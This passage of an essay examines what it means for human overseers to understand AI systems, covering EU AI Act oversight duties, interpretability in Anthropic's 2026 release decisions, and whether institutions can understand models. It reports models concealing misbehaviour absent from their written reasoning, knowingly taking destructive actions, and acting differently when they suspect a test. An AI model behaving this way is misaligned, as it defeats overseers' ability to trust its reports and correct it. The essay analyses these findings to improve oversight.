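The bank also has duties. *EU AI Act human oversight* explains that Article 26(2) requires organisations that deploy a high-risk system to give its overseers competence, training, authority and support. But none of these provisions requires anyone to show that a particular overseer understands the system. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists proper understanding and awareness of automation bias among the requirements that traditional compliance tests cannot easily address. An inspector can confirm that a manual exists and that the staff attended a course, but an overseer who can only repeat the manual would pass that inspection.

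In July 2026 the EU amended the Act. The amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leave the wording of Article 14 unchanged but postpone the rules for high-risk systems. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, these rules will apply from December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as assessing people's creditworthiness, and from August 2028 to AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws. For some of those products, the European Commission may limit the requirements of Article 14 where the law governing the product protects people at least as well.

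The amendments also weaken the duty in Article 4 on the AI literacy of staff. Organisations now need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". Such a guarantee might well be impossible, but the change fits the rest of the Act, which regulates the conditions under which people could come to understand a system and leaves open whether they do.

### Interpretability in release decisions

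Developers decide whether to release a model long before any loan officer uses it. Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about new models, show what part interpretability played in such decisions in 2026.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) reports that the company held a 24-hour alignment review before allowing an early version of the model into widespread use by its own staff, the first time it had done this. Interpretability researchers took part, according to *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the card. The card's later analyses used features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" (listed in *White-Box Interpretability*). Features for rule-breaking and concealment were active while the model misbehaved, even when its written reasoning gave no sign of this.

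An overseer who read only the transcripts would have missed that. But the labels support only limited inferences, for the same reasons as a "deception" label, and they were not the main basis for the release decision. Anthropic withheld the model from the general public largely because it was so good at hacking. The review before internal use also had limits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most concerning behaviour emerged only after that review, while Anthropic's staff were using the model under monitoring.

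In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware that these actions were transgressive. This rules out one innocent explanation, that the model had simply failed to notice a rule. Anthropic released the model anyway. Earlier evidence, including evidence from inside the network, had left the company's rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "very low". In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the rating to "low", citing what the model had done in the world in incidents during cybersecurity tests.

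By November, Anthropic was using interpretability to judge how far it could rely on its other tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the procedure for Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge then scored from 1 to 10 how strongly the model treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more meant that the evidence linked this awareness to a particular choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. AISI's 96% is higher partly because it counts every case in which the model considered that it might be in a test, whether or not this affected what it did.

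cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction. The objection is a strong one. A model that notices a test and becomes more careful makes the results look too good, while one that notices a test and decides that nothing in it is real may make them look too bad. Anthropic had come closer to an answer for Mythos Preview, where its researchers suppressed the internal patterns related to evaluation awareness and found that deceptive behaviour increased, by more than in recent earlier models.

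No formula turns such findings into a decision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then rates the risk by feel, though he thinks most of the decisions are good. Elgin would not regard the lack of a formula as a fault, since people weigh commitments against one another in reflective equilibrium without one. But the lack of a formula makes the decision hard for an outsider to check.

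### Usefulness as the standard

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had found that simple probes beat labelled features at detecting harmful requests. At the end of 2025, the team changed how it judges its own work. Nanda (2025) explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the team stopped aiming for a complete understanding of models. It now chooses problems that matter for safety and measures whether a method helps to solve them on today's models. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, reports that Nanda no longer sees a path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking.

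Nanda's example is a test of Claude Sonnet. Anthropic's researchers wanted to know how the model would behave if it did not suspect it was being tested. They used activation steering, which adds a pattern to a model's activity or subtracts one from it. This simple method worked better than complicated ones.

The new standard seems much like Elgin's, since she also thinks people show their grasp of something by using it. In the steering example, the two standards largely agree. If researchers subtract the pattern for "this is a test" and the model begins to deceive people, they have learned that the pattern affected whether the model was deceptive. They can infer that its good test results may not carry over to ordinary use, and act on that. They have some understanding of the model even if they know nothing about how the pattern arises.

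A method can meet DeepMind's standard but not Elgin's if it works and nobody learns anything from it. Suppose a company installs a probe that blocks 99% of harmful requests. By DeepMind's standard this is a success. By Elgin's it may not be, because the company's staff may be unable to infer anything new about the model. Like the driver from Kansas, they get the right result without knowing why. The probe is still useful, and a company would be foolish to reject it. But when users begin to phrase harmful requests in a new way, the staff won't know whether the probe still works until they test it again.

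They also differ over whose success counts. DeepMind's team measures what a method achieves on a task, often when the researchers who built it are using it. On Elgin's account, a person understands only if they can use the explanation themselves. A method that helps an expert at DeepMind find a fault may not help an auditor who receives a two-page description of it.

Even sympathetic readers have worried about measuring progress by tasks. *Balancing rigor and utility* endorses the change but warns of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less accurate once people aim at it. For instance, a team could raise its score by improving its tools only on implanted behaviours, without getting better at explaining ordinary ones. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* goes further, arguing that the practical measure will crowd out the attempt to understand, so researchers should commit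 to one or the other.

That seems too pessimistic, because researchers can choose tasks that require understanding, such as predicting how a model will behave after an untried modification or repairing a fault without causing new ones. A reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one of the posts that announced the change, raised the better objection that Newton and Darwin could not have known in advance what their theories would be good for, and might never have found them if they had worked only on problems with a foreseeable use. This is a reason for some researchers to keep pursuing understanding for its own sake, but it does not much help an overseer who has to approve or reject a system this month.

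### Relying on a specialist

The person who approves a system is rarely the person who studied it. A specialist may spend weeks on a circuit, then write a one-page summary for an official who has never seen an attribution graph. It would be unreasonable to require the official to repeat the work.

In *Epistemic Ecology*, Elgin argues that autonomy and dependence support each other. People need methods, categories and standards of evidence to think for themselves, and they get most of these from their community. The community in turn depends on members who think for themselves, because otherwise nobody would notice when a standard was bad. In *True Enough* she used an idea from Kant to argue that this requires each person to accept only what they could defend to others who have an equal say in setting the community's standards.

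The official can depend on the specialist in this way only if the specialist's field has shared standards. Cardiologists have them for reading an ECG trace, but interpretability researchers have not agreed, for example, on how complete a circuit must be before anyone may base an approval on it. The official is therefore relying more on one person's judgement than a hospital manager does when accepting a cardiologist's report.

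Suppose the specialist's summary states that the network did not use postcodes in tests on 2,000 salaried applicants in March. An official who understands the summary will not extend it to self-employed applicants, and will ask for new tests if the supplier retrains the network in June. The official also knows whom to ask about the method, what result would have led to the opposite conclusion, and who will have to explain if the summary turns out to be wrong. This official still trusts the specialist, but can check whether that trust is justified, and the specialist has to answer for the summary. Another official who signs again in June because the same respected specialist has initialled the page is deferring, and would have signed even if the tests had never taken place.

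Checks can also be weaker than they appear. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out its case on misalignment as a series of numbered claims with a list of limitations, including that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. An outside reader can therefore dispute one claim and see what else depends on it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the case for the research organisation METR. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they disclose that they worked from the report alone and that Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, though it made no redactions. They could judge whether the argument held together but could not examine the evidence behind it.

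An official who read both documents would have better grounds for trust than one who read only Anthropic's, but the two are not independent sources, because METR's information came from Anthropic. The report also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, which is even less independent. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found a related problem in the June card, where some of the main results depended on internal tests and configurations that outsiders cannot use. Simula says this is common in the industry, and that Anthropic discloses more than OpenAI or Google about some matters.

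### Whether an institution can understand what no member does

If the specialist understands the circuit, a manager understands the applicants and the official understands the law, perhaps the bank as a whole understands its network although none of them does. This is less strange given that groups can do things none of their members could do alone, and that Elgin already allows that a book can contain an understanding of evolution.

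The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied such a group on a US Navy ship in the 1980s. To find the ship's position, two sailors took the bearings of landmarks, another recorded them, and a plotter drew them as lines on a chart. One day the ship lost power near a harbour and its gyrocompass failed, so the team had to correct every bearing by arithmetic. They struggled at first, but over the next few dozen bearings they settled into an efficient way of dividing up the sums, which nobody had planned or could have described at the time.

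If grasp is know-how, the team grasped something that none of its members did. The team also had a tether, because three accurate bearings produce lines that nearly meet at a point, so the team could tell at once from a large triangle on the chart that somebody had made a mistake. It is more doubtful that the team accepted its new procedure in Elgin's full sense, because acceptance involves reflection and nobody had reflected on the procedure as a whole.

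A bank can easily have all the commitments it needs without the know-how to connect them. Suppose the specialist knows that the surrogate covers only salaried applicants, a branch manager knows that 30% of new applicants are self-employed, and a compliance officer knows that loan officers use the surrogate to explain every refusal. Together, these facts imply that the loan officers are giving many people explanations that don't apply to them. If the three never talk to one another, nobody draws this conclusion and the loan officers keep giving these explanations.

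So an institution can probably understand a system that no member understands, provided its members combine their knowledge when a question requires it. The bank can test this as it would test a person. It could announce a change that no document covers, such as a plan to lend to students, and see whether a correct warning about the surrogate reaches the official before the first student applies. It could then repeat the test while the specialist is on holiday. If the warning doesn't arrive this time, most of the bank's understanding belonged to one employee.

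Even with shared understanding, the official would still need some of their own. Article 14 is about the natural persons who carry out the oversight, so a bank probably could not comply by pointing to what its departments know between them. In practice, the official also has to see, when the warning arrives, that it is a reason to stop using the surrogate for students. No colleague can do that for them if they are the only one with the authority to stop it.
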